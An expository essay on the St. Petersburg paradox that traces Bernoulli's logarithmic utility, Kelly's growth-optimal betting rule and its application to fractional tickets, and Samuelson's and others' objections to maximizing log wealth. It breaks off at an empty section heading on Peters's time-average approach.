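# The Kelly criterion and log-optimal betting as a resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox

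## The St. Petersburg game and Bernoulli's logarithmic answer

The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a gamble whose expected payout is infinite, though hardly anyone would pay much to play it. Nicolaus Bernoulli posed it in 1713. In 1738 his cousin Daniel Bernoulli published the best-known answer, that the value of money to a person grows with the logarithm of their total wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of value. The Kelly criterion, or log-optimal betting, is a rule for choosing how much to stake on a bet. John L. Kelly Jr. of Bell Labs derived it in 1956 by asking which stakes make a gambler's wealth grow fastest over many bets. His answer contains the same logarithm, even though he did not start from what money is worth to its owner.

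### The game and its infinite expectation

A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss k, the player receives 2^k dollars: $2 for heads at once, $4 for tails and then heads, $8 after two tails, and so on. The probability that the game ends on toss k is 2^(−k). The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, which here gives

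½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

Each further toss doubles the prize and halves the chance of reaching it, so every term in the expected payoff equals one dollar. There are infinitely many terms, so the expected payoff is infinite.

Someone who values gambles by their expected value should therefore pay any finite price for one ticket. Yet half of all games pay $2, three quarters pay no more than $4, and only one in 32 pays $64 or more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that this is not strictly a paradox, because nobody has derived a contradiction. It looks more like a counterexample to the principle of maximizing expected value. The entry also gives a stronger version, in which three claims do conflict: the ticket is worth more than any finite amount, the player knows that the prize will be finite, and it is irrational to knowingly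 pay more than one will receive. A bettor who follows the principle must also prefer the ticket to every prize it could yield, as the philosopher James Joyce objected, and would therefore be disappointed by any result.

Estimates of how little people would pay are mostly writers' impressions. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) puts the ceiling for most people at $20. Nicolaus Bernoulli thought any reasonable man would gladly sell the ticket for twenty ducats. His version had prizes half as large, so his figure corresponds to $40 here. Any modest figure produces the paradox, because the expected value is infinite.

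A rival answer is that no casino could pay the larger prizes. Ben Lynn, in *Daniel Bernoulli's Utility*, ends the game at toss 32 at the latest. With the payoffs used here, the top prize is then about $4.3 billion and the ticket's expected value is $33. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hájek and Smithson's reply that the expected value is infinite again if the player gives any probability above zero to the bank being able to pay in full.

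### From Nicolaus Bernoulli to Cramer

Nicolaus posed the original problem with a die in a letter of 9 September 1713 to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. He asked how much a player could expect to win by rolling until a six appears, if the prize starts at 1 coin and doubles with each additional roll. Montmort replied that such problems "have no difficulty" but did not work out the sum. Nicolaus calculated an expectation of minus one quarter of a coin, which he took as a sign that the true value was more than infinite. Richard Pulskamp translated the exchange in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013).

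In 1728 Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin. He suggested that sensible people would not pay an infinite price because they value money by the use they can make of it, whereas mathematicians value it by its quantity. If sums above 2^24 coins (about 17 million) give no more pleasure than 2^24 itself, the ticket is worth 13 coins. If pleasure grows as the square root of the prize, it is worth about 2.9. Cramer's prizes begin at one coin, so with the payoffs used here the values are $26 and $5.83. He admitted that the cap was not exactly right, since 100 million surely pleases more than 10 million, and he doubted that anyone could find a really reasonable rule. But he needed only to show that some such rule made the price finite.

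### Bernoulli's logarithm

Daniel Bernoulli sent a draft of his own theory to Nicolaus in 1731, before he knew of Cramer's letter. It was published in 1738 in the journal of the St. Petersburg Academy, from which the paradox takes its name, and in English translation as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). Bernoulli distinguished the price of a thing, which is the same for everyone, from its utility, which depends on the person and their circumstances. He proposed judging a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

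To find the utility of money he made one assumption, that a very small gain brings an increase in utility inversely proportional to the wealth already owned. If x is wealth, u is utility and b is a constant, then

du = b dx / x

Adding up these small increases from a starting wealth w gives u = b ln(x/w), where ln is the natural logarithm. The constant b only fixes the unit of measurement, so we can set it to 1. Going from $100 to $200 adds as much utility as going from $1 million to $2 million.

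Bernoulli supported the assumption by comparing two men. One has a fortune of 100,000 ducats and a yearly income of 5,000, and the other has the same numbers in half-ducats. He argued that a ducat means as much to the richer man as a half-ducat does to the poorer, so a gain of one ducat gives the poorer man twice the utility. This takes for granted that a man with half as much of everything is in the same position on a smaller scale, which is already the claim that only proportions matter, as the logarithm expresses. Bernoulli called the assumption highly probable and allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who owns 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom.

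Logarithmic utility makes the expected utility of the game finite. Suppose someone with wealth w plays for free. If the game ends on toss k, they have w + 2^k dollars, which is at most (w + 1) × 2^k, so the logarithm of their final wealth is at most ln(w + 1) + k ln 2. The game ends on toss k with probability 2^(−k), so the expected value of k is 2 and the expected logarithm is at most ln(w + 1) + 2 ln 2. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) explains that the logarithm turns exponentially growing prizes into linearly growing utilities. Since the probabilities halve with each toss, the expected utility stays finite, though it would not for the much faster-growing prizes that Karl Menger considered in 1934.

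### What a ticket is worth

The break-even price is the ticket price c at which buying one whole ticket leaves the expected logarithm of wealth unchanged. For a player whose total wealth before the bet, or bankroll, is w, it solves

Σ 2^(−k) ln(w − c + 2^k) = ln w

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. No neat formula gives c, but a computer finds it quickly. At a bankroll of $1,000 the price is about $10.95, and at $1,000,000 it is about $20.87. So a thousandfold increase in wealth, which is almost exactly ten doublings, raises the price by just under ten dollars.

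The price rises by about a dollar with each doubling of the bankroll because of the logarithm's shape. The curve is nearly straight over changes that are small compared with the bankroll, so each prize in that range contributes almost the full dollar that it adds to the expected value. Once the prizes are larger than the bankroll, their contributions shrink fast. The price in dollars is therefore roughly the number of tosses needed for the prize to reach the size of the bankroll, and doubling the bankroll adds one more prize that counts almost in full. For a large bankroll w, the price is the base-2 logarithm of w plus about 94 cents. A buyer therefore needs a bankroll of some $570 billion before $40, the equivalent of Nicolaus's twenty ducats, becomes an acceptable price.

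The break-even price differs from the ticket's value to someone who already owns it, because a buyer starts the game poorer by the cost of the ticket. To an owner, the ticket is worth the sure sum that would raise the logarithm of wealth by as much as the ticket raises it on average. Bernoulli calculated this value for prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 ducats and so on. He found that the ticket is worth exactly two ducats to a man with nothing, about three to a man with 10 ducats, about four to a man with 100, and about six to a man with 1,000. For the payoffs used here, both the fortune and the value are doubled, so the ticket is worth $4 to a penniless owner.

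Elsewhere in the same paper Bernoulli gave a general condition for the highest stake that a person should risk. He set the utility lost by paying the stake and winning nothing equal to the expected utility of the prizes, and he computed the latter as if the ticket had been free:

ln w − ln(w − c) = Σ 2^(−k) ln(w + 2^k) − ln w

Ole Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, noticed that this equation differs from the break-even condition that economists usually credit to Bernoulli. The three calculations give these results for the game.

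| Bankroll | Value to an owner | Break-even price | Bernoulli's highest stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $4.50 | $3.35 | $1.38 |
| $100 | $7.89 | $7.79 | $7.32 |
| $1,000 | $10.97 | $10.95 | $10.85 |
| $1,000,000 | $20.87 | $20.87 | $20.87 |

The distinction matters a good deal for the player with $2, though hardly at all for rich players. At the break-even price, this player would borrow $1.35 to buy the ticket, which is safe because the ticket pays at least $2. Under the highest-stake condition, the same player should refuse to buy the ticket for $1.50, even though the purchase guarantees a profit. Peters makes this objection in general form in *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738* and adds that, under the condition, nobody should ever pay a dollar for a dollar.

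The highest-stake condition agrees exactly with expected utility in an even-odds bet where the player either gains one amount or loses another, which is the case Bernoulli used to illustrate it. It disagrees with expected utility for a ticket, because the player loses the ticket's price in every outcome, including the good ones. To price the St. Petersburg ticket for a buyer, Bernoulli subtracted the price from every outcome and wrote down what is now the break-even equation. Peters first claimed that Bernoulli had never written this equation, but corrected the claim in a later post. Peters still treats the equation as Bernoulli's approximation to the highest-stake condition. The more natural reading is that Bernoulli presents the equation as giving the exact price, and the owner's value as an approximation to that price when the buyer is rich.

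### Why the logarithm?

Logarithmic utility avoids the absurd result of an infinite price, but so do many other functions. Cramer applied his square root only to the prize. One can also apply it to total wealth, as Bernoulli did with the logarithm. The break-even price is then about $12.93 at a bankroll of $1,000 and $22.87 at $1,000,000, roughly two dollars above the logarithmic price in both cases. People's reluctance to buy a ticket is too imprecise to distinguish between the two functions.

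In *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* (2011), Ziemba and MacLean note that many concave utility functions, where each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, give the game a finite value, but concavity alone does not guarantee this. Their counterexample is the utility function x / log(x + A), where x is wealth and A is a constant above 2. Its increments shrink so slowly that the terms of the expected utility fall off only like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, a series with no finite sum.

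Bernoulli defended his theory by arguing that its results agree with experience. In one of his examples, a merchant ships goods worth 10,000 rubles on a route where one ship in twenty sinks. Insurance costs 800 rubles, against an average loss of 500. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should buy it if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles, and that an insurer with more than 14,243 rubles should sell it. This explains well why both sides can gain from insurance. But a square-root utility function would also lead poorer merchants to buy and richer insurers to sell, with different thresholds, so the example supports diminishing returns to wealth in general but is only weak evidence for the logarithm in particular.

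The two functions differ more seriously in how they treat ruin. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so no prize could justify staking everything on a coin toss. Bernoulli wrote that a man who does so "acts like a simpleton", however great the possible gain. With the square root of total wealth, the same toss is worth taking if winning would leave the player with more than four times the original fortune. Bernoulli does not seem to have thought this difference important. When he learned of Cramer's work, he called the agreement between their theories miraculous, which Peters takes as evidence that Bernoulli did not consider the logarithm essential.

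Nicolaus Bernoulli was unconvinced for another reason. In 1732 he told Daniel that the theory was "most ingenious" but did not solve the problem. He wanted to know what one player justly owes another for the advantage the game confers, and he thought the pleasure a particular buyer takes in money was irrelevant. He preferred to treat very small probabilities as zero. His objection has some force if the question is what price is fair between two people, because a fair price cannot depend on the buyer's bankroll, but much less if Daniel's theory is taken as advice to someone deciding whether to buy.

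That person can still ask why the function should be the logarithm. Peters finds it unsatisfying that Bernoulli could only postulate it, since people who disagree about how fast the value of money diminishes have no easy way to settle the matter. An argument that didn't depend on anyone's feelings about money would give a better reason to exclude the square root, and Kelly's argument from growth is one.

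## How Kelly derived his rule, and how it bets on the St. Petersburg game

Kelly derived his rule while working on a problem about communication. In 1948 Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel, such as a crackling telephone line, transmits information, and proved that a sender who encodes messages suitably can reach this rate with as few errors as desired. Many engineers suspected that the rate also had a meaning when messages are not encoded, and Kelly (1956) sought that meaning in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. He could have assigned a penalty to each kind of error, as the utility theory of the time allowed, but he thought this too general to teach much about communication. He instead looked for a real situation in which someone profits from what comes over the channel, and chose gambling.

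### The gambler with a private wire

The gambler in Kelly's example bets on baseball games between two equally matched teams. He learns each result over a private wire before the public does, while he can still bet at even money. If the wire is never wrong, he should stake everything every time, and after N bets he has 2^N times his original bankroll.

Suppose the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q, where q is more than one half. Each dollar staked returns 2q dollars on average, so staking everything still maximizes expected wealth, which after N bets is (2q)^N times the starting amount. But the first wrong tip leaves the gambler with nothing. If q is 0.6, expected wealth after 20 bets is 38 times the original bankroll, but the chance that he still has any money is about one in 27,000. If he does, he has about a million times what he started with. As with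 a St. Petersburg ticket, the average comes from a huge prize he will almost certainly not receive. If he keeps betting indefinitely, he goes broke with probability one.

Kelly therefore let the gambler stake a fixed fraction f of the bankroll each time. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses in N bets, in whatever order they come, an initial bankroll V₀ has become

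V_N = (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L V₀

He defined the growth rate G as the long-run average change per bet in the logarithm of wealth, using logarithms to base 2, so that G = 1 means doubling on every bet. The law of large numbers ensures that the share of winning bets approaches q and the share of losing bets approaches p. So with probability one

G = q log(1 + f) + p log(1 − f)

The slope of this curve is zero where q/(1 + f) = p/(1 − f), which gives f = q − p. That is the Kelly fraction, the share of the bankroll that maximizes growth.

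The same calculation applies to a gambler with no wire who bets at even money on a coin that he knows lands heads 60% of the time. He should stake 0.6 − 0.4, or 20% of his bankroll, on heads at every toss. In *The Kelly Criterion*, Ben Lynn calculates a growth rate of 0.029 in base-2 logarithms, or about 2.03% per toss, which doubles the bankroll roughly every 34 tosses.

Smaller stakes make the bankroll grow more slowly, and much larger ones shrink it even though every bet is favorable. Staking 10% of the bankroll each time makes it grow by about 1.5% per toss. At about 39% the growth rate is zero, and anyone who always stakes more than that will lose nearly everything in the long run. This happens because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. For example, someone who loses 40% of a bankroll and then wins 40% of what remains has 84% of the original sum.

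Lynn also gives an example with longer odds. A loaded die shows six with probability 0.2, and a bet on six wins five times the stake. The expected profit is 20 cents per dollar, as with the coin, but the Kelly fraction is only 4% and growth falls to 0.38% per roll. When the same expected profit depends on a rarer and larger prize, the Kelly stake is smaller. This matters for the St. Petersburg game because most of its expected value comes from very rare prizes.

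Few people seem to choose these stakes by instinct. For *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 people with financial or quantitative training $25 each and half an hour to bet on a 60/40 coin, with winnings capped at $250. Lynn reports that 28% went bust and only 21% reached the cap, which he estimates about 95% would have reached by following Kelly. Haghani and Dewey acknowledge that the cap means the Kelly criterion was not necessarily the best strategy in this game, but going bust on a favorable coin is hard to defend under any strategy. So Kelly's argument is better read as advice than as a description of how people bet.

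### Growth and information

Putting f = q − p into the formula for G gives the highest growth rate available to the gambler with the wire:

G_max = 1 + p log p + q log q

This is Shannon's transmission rate for the wire. A wire that is right 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits of information per game, and 0.029 is also the highest growth rate a gambler can get by using it. With a perfect wire, which carries one bit per game, he can double his money each time. A wire that is right half the time carries no information and gives him no growth.

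Kelly then extended the result to events with many possible outcomes, such as horse races. He began with fair odds, where a winning one-dollar bet returns one dollar divided by the probability that the public gives that outcome. The gambler spreads his whole bankroll over the outcomes, and it grows fastest when the share he bets on each equals its probability given the tip. Kelly expressed this maximum growth rate using Shannon's entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits as the average of −log₂ of the probability of the outcome that occurs. The rate equals the entropy before the tip minus the average entropy after it, which is the amount of information the wire carries.

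A race with four equally likely horses has an entropy of two bits, and at fair odds each winning dollar returns four. Suppose a tip before each race changes the probabilities to ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, with the favorite varying from race to race. The tip lowers the entropy to 1.75 bits, so it carries a quarter of a bit of information. The gambler puts half his money on the favorite, a quarter on the second horse and an eighth on each of the others. He doubles his bankroll with probability ½, keeps it unchanged with probability ¼ and halves it with probability ¼. His average change in log₂ wealth per race is therefore ½ − ¼ = ¼, which equals the number of bits in the tip.

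The odds do not have to be fair. If the track takes no cut, the logarithm of each return splits into one term for the share staked and another for the odds, and the gambler controls only the first. He therefore bets in proportion to his probabilities whatever odds are posted, and odds that differ from the public's probabilities can only help him. When he bets this way on a race with m horses at equal odds, the growth rate and the entropy always add up to log m, which Thomas Cover calls a conservation law in *The natural mathematics arising in information theory and investment*. When the track takes a cut, the gambler may need to hold some money back. Kelly found that the gambler may also make some bets with a negative expected profit, because they pay when his better bets lose.

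The link with information is surprising, and it explains why this work appeared in an engineering journal. But it adds rather little support for using the logarithm, because the match depends on the gambler already wanting to maximize G. Kelly conceded that if betting stopped after N rounds, the right stake would depend on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune. For the rest of the paper, he assumed that the gambler maximizes G.

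### Why the logarithm appears

Kelly's gambler maximizes the expected logarithm of his wealth at every bet, as Bernoulli's would. Kelly wrote that the reason has "nothing to do with the value function which he attached to his money". Reinvested winnings multiply, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the law of large numbers applies to the logarithm of wealth over many bets. On this account, the logarithm comes from how the bets combine, and two gamblers who feel very differently about money should stake the same fraction of their wealth if both want the fastest growth.

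Kelly gave an exception to his rule. Suppose a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. His winnings then add up rather than compound, so he doesn't need logarithms. He should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return, and with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. As Kelly said, the criterion depends on being able to reinvest profits and to choose the size of each stake.

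Kelly compared his gambler only with others who bet fixed fractions, and he left open whether someone who adjusts the stakes in response to earlier results could do better. Leo Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, answered this question for bets with finitely many outcomes, repeated independently. For any rival strategy, including one that depends on the entire past, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's converges with probability one to a finite limit whose expected value is at most one. If the sum of the rival's shortfalls in expected log wealth grows without bound, the Kelly bettor's wealth eventually exceeds any multiple of the rival's.

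Breiman's other main theorem is that, as the target fortune grows, the Kelly bettor's expected number of bets to reach it becomes at least as small as any other strategy's, provided the returns meet a technical condition that most ordinary games satisfy. However, a different strategy gives the best chance of reaching a fixed target in a fixed number of bets. The economist Paul Samuelson went further and regarded the logarithm as only one of many possible utility functions.

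The St. Petersburg game has infinitely many outcomes, so Breiman's theorems don't cover it. In *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, Algoet and Cover (1988) proved that no strategy can keep pulling ahead of the log-optimal one at an exponential rate, whatever the distribution of the returns, including those with infinitely many outcomes. Cover also gives a bound that holds from the first bet onward. A rival who starts with the same wealth as the Kelly bettor has at most a one in ten chance of ever being ten times richer, and at most a one in a hundred chance of ever being a hundred times richer.

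### Buying shares of a St. Petersburg ticket

Kelly's paper never mentions the St. Petersburg game, and his method doesn't fit the usual version well. In that version the player must buy one whole ticket or none, so the method can only test whether buying raises the expected logarithm of wealth. This gives the same break-even price as before, about $10.95 for someone with $1,000. The Kelly criterion is more useful when the player can choose how much to stake.

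Suppose a full ticket costs c dollars and the player may buy any share of one, or several, with the prize in proportion. The game repeats with independent tosses, and the player stakes a fraction b of the bankroll each time. If heads first appears on toss k, each dollar staked returns 2^k/c dollars, so the growth rate is

G(b) = Σ 2^(−k) log(1 − b + b 2^k/c)

and the Kelly fraction is the b between 0 and 1 that makes this as large as possible.

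The player should stake something at every finite ticket price. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) states the general rule that the best stake is above zero whenever at least one available bet has a positive expected profit. A St. Petersburg ticket has an infinite expected payout, so it always meets this condition. The logarithm determines how much to stake, but whether to bet at all still depends on expected value.

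A small enough share of a $20 ticket is worth buying, even though only one game in 16 pays more than $20. Halving the share, like doubling the bankroll of someone who buys a whole ticket, makes one more prize count for almost the full dollar it adds to the expected payout. When the share is small enough, more than 20 prizes count this way, and together they outweigh the price.

The player should stake the whole bankroll at any ticket price up to $3. Moving a little of a full stake back into cash helps only if the expected value of c/2^k, the ticket price divided by the payoff, is more than one. That expected value is c × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = c/3, which is more than one only when the price is above $3. A full stake at these prices cannot bankrupt the player, because the smallest payoff is $2, and a player who paid $3 per ticket loses at most a third of the bankroll in a round.

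Staking everything still makes wealth grow at prices somewhat above $3, although it is no longer the best choice. The average of log₂ of the payoff is 2, so a full stake multiplies wealth by 4/c per round in the long run, and wealth grows only if the ticket costs less than $4. *A quantum double-or-nothing game* (2023) gives 4 units as the most that a follower of Bernoulli would pay for the game. That limit applies to a player who must put the entire bankroll into tickets every time. It equals Bernoulli's value for an owner with no other money, but it is far below what he would have advised a wealthy buyer to pay.

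László Györfi and Péter Kevei, in *St. Petersburg portfolio games* (2009), studied the case where the price is exactly $4, which they described as an equivalent commission of three quarters of the stake. A player's wealth has a growth rate of zero if the player puts it all into tickets or keeps it all in cash. Staking 38.5% each round and holding the rest in cash raises the growth rate to 0.149 bits, or about 10.9%, a round. The cash limits the losses from the many small payoffs, and the tickets still bring in the occasional large one.

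Solving the same problem at other prices gives the following results.

| Price of a full ticket | Best stake, as a share of bankroll | Growth per round at the best stake | Growth per round if everything is staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| $4 | 38.5% | 10.9% | 0% |
| $5 | 18% | 4.4% | −20% |
| $10 | 0.7% | 0.1% | −60% |
| $20 | 0.001% | 0.0001% | −80% |

The best stake shrinks quickly as the ticket price rises, but it never reaches zero. At high prices, each extra dollar roughly halves the number of tickets worth buying. A player with $1,000 should spend about $7 when a ticket costs $10, but only a little over one cent when it costs $20. At $20, the bankroll would take about 700,000 rounds to double, so the bet is hardly worth making.

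Playing several independent games simultaneously allows much larger stakes, because a good result in one can make up for poor results in the others. At $4 a ticket, Györfi and Kevei found that a player with two games should stake 36.4% of the bankroll on each, and that a player with three or more should divide the whole bankroll equally among them. The growth rate is then 0.421 bits a round with three games and 0.765 with eight. Their simulations for *On the rate of convergence of the St. Petersburg game* (2010) gave about 1.35 bits with 64 games, enough to multiply wealth by two and a half each round. The growth rate has no upper limit as the number of games increases, although it rises extremely slowly. At any finite price, a player with enough simultaneous games could therefore stake everything and still have a positive growth rate.

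Kelly's exception covers a player who buys one full ticket a week out of a steady income and puts all the winnings aside. Györfi and Kevei recount William Feller's theorem that the total payout from n tickets is close to n log₂ n dollars when n is large. The average payout per ticket therefore keeps rising, and later work by Chow and Robbins implies that with probability one it eventually rises above any fixed price and stays there. Given enough time, this player comes out ahead at any finite price, but the wait is on the order of a thousand weeks for a $10 ticket and a million weeks, or some 20,000 years, for a $20 one.

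When the player can buy shares of a St. Petersburg ticket, the best stake under Kelly's method is finite but above zero at every price, so the method does not by itself put a finite price on the game. Bernoulli's finite price applies to an indivisible ticket, which forces a buyer with $1,000 to risk far more than the best amount once the price is high.

This assumes, as Breiman did, that money is infinitely divisible. If the smallest stake is one cent, a player with $1,000 should stop buying when the price of a full ticket exceeds about $22, because even one cent is then too much to risk. The highest acceptable price is finite again, but it now depends on the smallest stake as well as on the player's wealth.

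## Does faster long-run growth justify the logarithm?

Kelly's theorem about growth does not by itself tell anyone how to bet. Turning it into advice takes an argument like this:

1. When a bettor reinvests the winnings, each bet adds its own independent amount to the logarithm of wealth, so the law of large numbers applies to the total.
2. Over enough bets, someone who maximizes expected log wealth will therefore end up richer than someone who follows an essentially different rule, with a probability that approaches one.
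3. A rational bettor should want this, and should therefore maximize expected log wealth.

Breiman and others proved the claims about wealth under mild conditions, but mathematics can't settle what a rational bettor should want. Few defenders of the rule have argued that point directly. Henry Latané did in his doctoral thesis, *Rational Decision Making in Portfolio Management* (1957), written the year after Kelly's paper. He proposed that an investor should maximize the chance of ending up with more than any other given strategy would have produced. He thought this aim rational when choices repeat and their effects accumulate, as they do for someone who reinvests a portfolio every year.

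### Samuelson's objection

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011), a reprint of his 1971 paper, Paul Samuelson agreed that the Kelly bettor is "virtually certain" to finish a long sequence with more wealth. But he denied that this makes the strategy optimal for any finite number of bets, or even approximately optimal when the number is large. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he conceded that the Kelly bettor will beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars", but still preferred to follow his own taste for risk.

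Fight Finance's teaching handout *Geometric and Arithmetic Averages* gives an example that it credits to Samuelson. A volatile investment multiplies money by 2.7 or 0.3, and a steadier one by 1.44 or 0.81, each at even odds. The average multiple is 1.5 for the volatile investment and 1.125 for the steadier one. But the geometric mean, which is the growth per round that an investor who reinvests everything can expect in the long run, is 0.9 for the volatile investment and 1.08 for the steadier one. A Kelly investor who has to choose between them therefore takes the steadier one.

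Suppose the same coin toss determines the return on both investments in each round. After 20 rounds, the volatile investment is ahead only if the coin has landed heads at least 13 times, which happens about 13% of the time. With ten heads and ten tails, a dollar in the volatile investment shrinks to 12 cents, while a dollar in the steady one grows to $4.66. Yet the expected value of a dollar in the volatile investment is about $3,325, against $10.50 for the steady one. About 96% of that $3,325 comes from 20-round sequences with 16 or more heads, which occur about once in 170 attempts.

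After 100 rounds, the volatile investment has only about a 1% chance of being ahead, but its expected value is three trillion times that of the steady one. Over longer horizons, it wins less often but by far larger amounts. Whether the rare large wins make up for the frequent losses depends on how much the bettor values very large sums, so a theorem about how often each investment wins is not enough to decide the question.

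Samuelson's proof uses utility functions that are powers of wealth, such as the square root. Because the rounds are independent and their results multiply, the expected square root of wealth after n rounds is the expected square root of one round's multiple, raised to the power n. The one-round figure is about 1.095 for the volatile investment and 1.05 for the steady one, so a bettor with this utility function prefers the volatile investment whether there is one round or a million. Over 20 rounds, this bettor values each dollar put in the volatile investment the same as a guaranteed $38, compared with $7 for the steady one.

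If this preference seems reckless enough to reject the square root, more cautious people can reject Kelly for the same reason. In letters to William Ziemba, Samuelson imagined two investors, Dick and Harriet, who can hold cash or a stock that multiplies money by 4 or by ¼ at even odds. Dick has logarithmic utility and keeps half his money in the stock. Harriet's utility is −1/w, where w is wealth, and she keeps two ninths of her money in it. To her, a round of her own policy is worth a certain gain of 11%, while a round of Dick's is worth the same as holding cash. After 20 rounds, Dick has more money than Harriet about three quarters of the time. Yet to her, 20 rounds of her policy are worth a certain $8.23 per starting dollar and 20 rounds of his are worth $1, and the gap grows with more rounds.

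### Playing forever, or against a rival

Kelly avoided the problem by assuming that his gambler cares only about the growth rate. The economist Harry Markowitz defended this more carefully, and Ziemba (2016) quotes his defense at length in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*. With probability one, the Kelly investor is eventually ahead of a given rival and stays ahead forever. Markowitz thought it reasonable to call this doing better in the long run, but added that it need not guide an investor with a finite life and money to spend soon.

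A Kelly bettor can take a long time to get ahead, and nobody knows in advance how long. On the 60/40 coin, a Kelly bettor who stakes 20% of the bankroll needs roughly 640 tosses to have a 90% chance of being ahead of a cautious rival who stakes 10%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, a paper in *Management Science*, reports that a moderate number of plays can be enough when risk is low, but that the wait is much longer for risky ventures. The longer wait is the relevant case for St. Petersburg tickets, which are extremely risky.

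Markowitz also pointed out that the answer depends on whether the investor's utility is a function of final wealth or of the growth rate achieved. If it is a function of final wealth, and stays the same however long the game lasts, Samuelson is right. If it is a function of the growth rate, the Kelly criterion becomes optimal as the game gets longer. Samuelson considered a criterion of this kind and called it arbitrary. One odd consequence is that an investor who cares only about growth rates must value an extra 1% a year equally over a decade and over a century, though it multiplies final wealth by about 1.1 in the first case and 2.7 in the second. Someone could consistently hold that view, but it is a view about the value of money, and Kelly had hoped to do without one.

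Others have defended the rule by its typical results. The forum post *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* objects to reasoning from the most probable sequence of wins and losses. The proportion of wins converges, but the number of wins can still differ from its expected value by a growing amount, and each extra win multiplies the whole bankroll. The post quotes John Wentworth's reply that maximizing median wealth, or wealth at any other fixed percentile, also leads to the Kelly rule. This is correct as the number of bets goes to infinity. It gives a reason to follow Kelly without logarithmic utility, but only to someone willing to judge a gamble by a single percentile and ignore how good or bad the other outcomes are.

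Thomas Cover's work suggests a defense that does not depend on the long run. *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (Bell and Cover, 1988) studies two investors who each try to finish ahead of the other, possibly after a single round. A rival who stakes everything on one toss of the 60/40 coin finishes ahead of the Kelly bettor 60% of the time. But if the Kelly bettor first exchanges each dollar for a random sum, spread evenly between $0 and $2, and then bets as usual, the rival's chance falls to exactly 50%, and no other strategy gives the rival a better chance.

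The proof uses the fact that a rival's wealth divided by the Kelly bettor's has an expected value of at most one, even if the rival randomizes too. The chance that a random number between 0 and 2 falls below this ratio is at most half the ratio, so the chance is on average at most one half.

In *Investing is Compression*, Oscar Stiffelman (2026), who works at an investment firm, argues that results like this refute Samuelson. He calls log-optimal investing objectively optimal and treats its success in short contests as the most important reason. But an investor wins such a contest by finishing ahead by any margin, and Samuelson rejected that standard. The winning strategy also begins with a gamble that a Kelly bettor should refuse, because exchanging a bankroll for a random sum between zero and twice its size lowers expected log wealth by as much as throwing away 26% of the bankroll. So even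 an investor with logarithmic utility would have to act against that utility to play the contest well.

### Ziemba's reply and half Kelly

Ziemba, who has used the Kelly criterion for decades in futures trading and at the racetrack, concedes nearly all of this. He calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct and agrees that maximizing expected log wealth maximizes no other utility, and that a long series of favorable bets can still end in heavy losses. He illustrates such losses with a simulation from his earlier work with Donald Hausch. An investor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. The chance of winning a bet ranges from 19% to 57%, and less likely wins pay more. Ziemba and Hausch ran the sequence 1,000 times with full Kelly stakes and 1,000 times with half Kelly, staking half the Kelly fraction and keeping the rest in cash.

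| Result after 700 bets | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Mean final wealth | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Runs ending above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |
| Runs ending at $1,000 or less | 130 | 46 |
| Runs ending at $500 or less | 84 | 10 |

Full Kelly doubles the median but nearly triples the chance of finishing no richer than at the start, and in the worst run it lost 98% of the money. The table also shows that the percentile argument applies only after many bets. At the fifth percentile, half Kelly still has slightly more than the original $1,000 after 700 favorable bets, while full Kelly has less than $500.

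Ziemba defends Kelly betting on practical grounds. Full Kelly usually produces far more wealth, and those who find it too risky can bet a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake. On the 60/40 coin, half Kelly lowers the growth rate by only about a quarter. Half Kelly is also close to the stake that maximizes Harriet's expected utility, and equals it if returns are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Samuelson told Ziemba that Harriet's preferences fit the evidence on investors better than Dick's. Half Kelly is therefore a sensible compromise, but the growth theorem is no reason to choose one half over one third or three quarters. That choice depends on how much risk the investor will accept.

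Ziemba also mentions successful investors who follow Kelly or seem to, including George Soros and Warren Buffett. He admits that he has no direct proof that these two do, and a list of winners leaves out anyone who bet the same way and failed. A better general argument is that betting more than the Kelly fraction lowers long-run growth and increases the swings in wealth. The Kelly fraction is a sound upper limit for anyone at least as risk-averse as logarithmic utility implies. But a bettor with square-root utility would still want to bet more, and Ziemba can call this overbetting only if he takes growth as the standard.

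### Peters's time average

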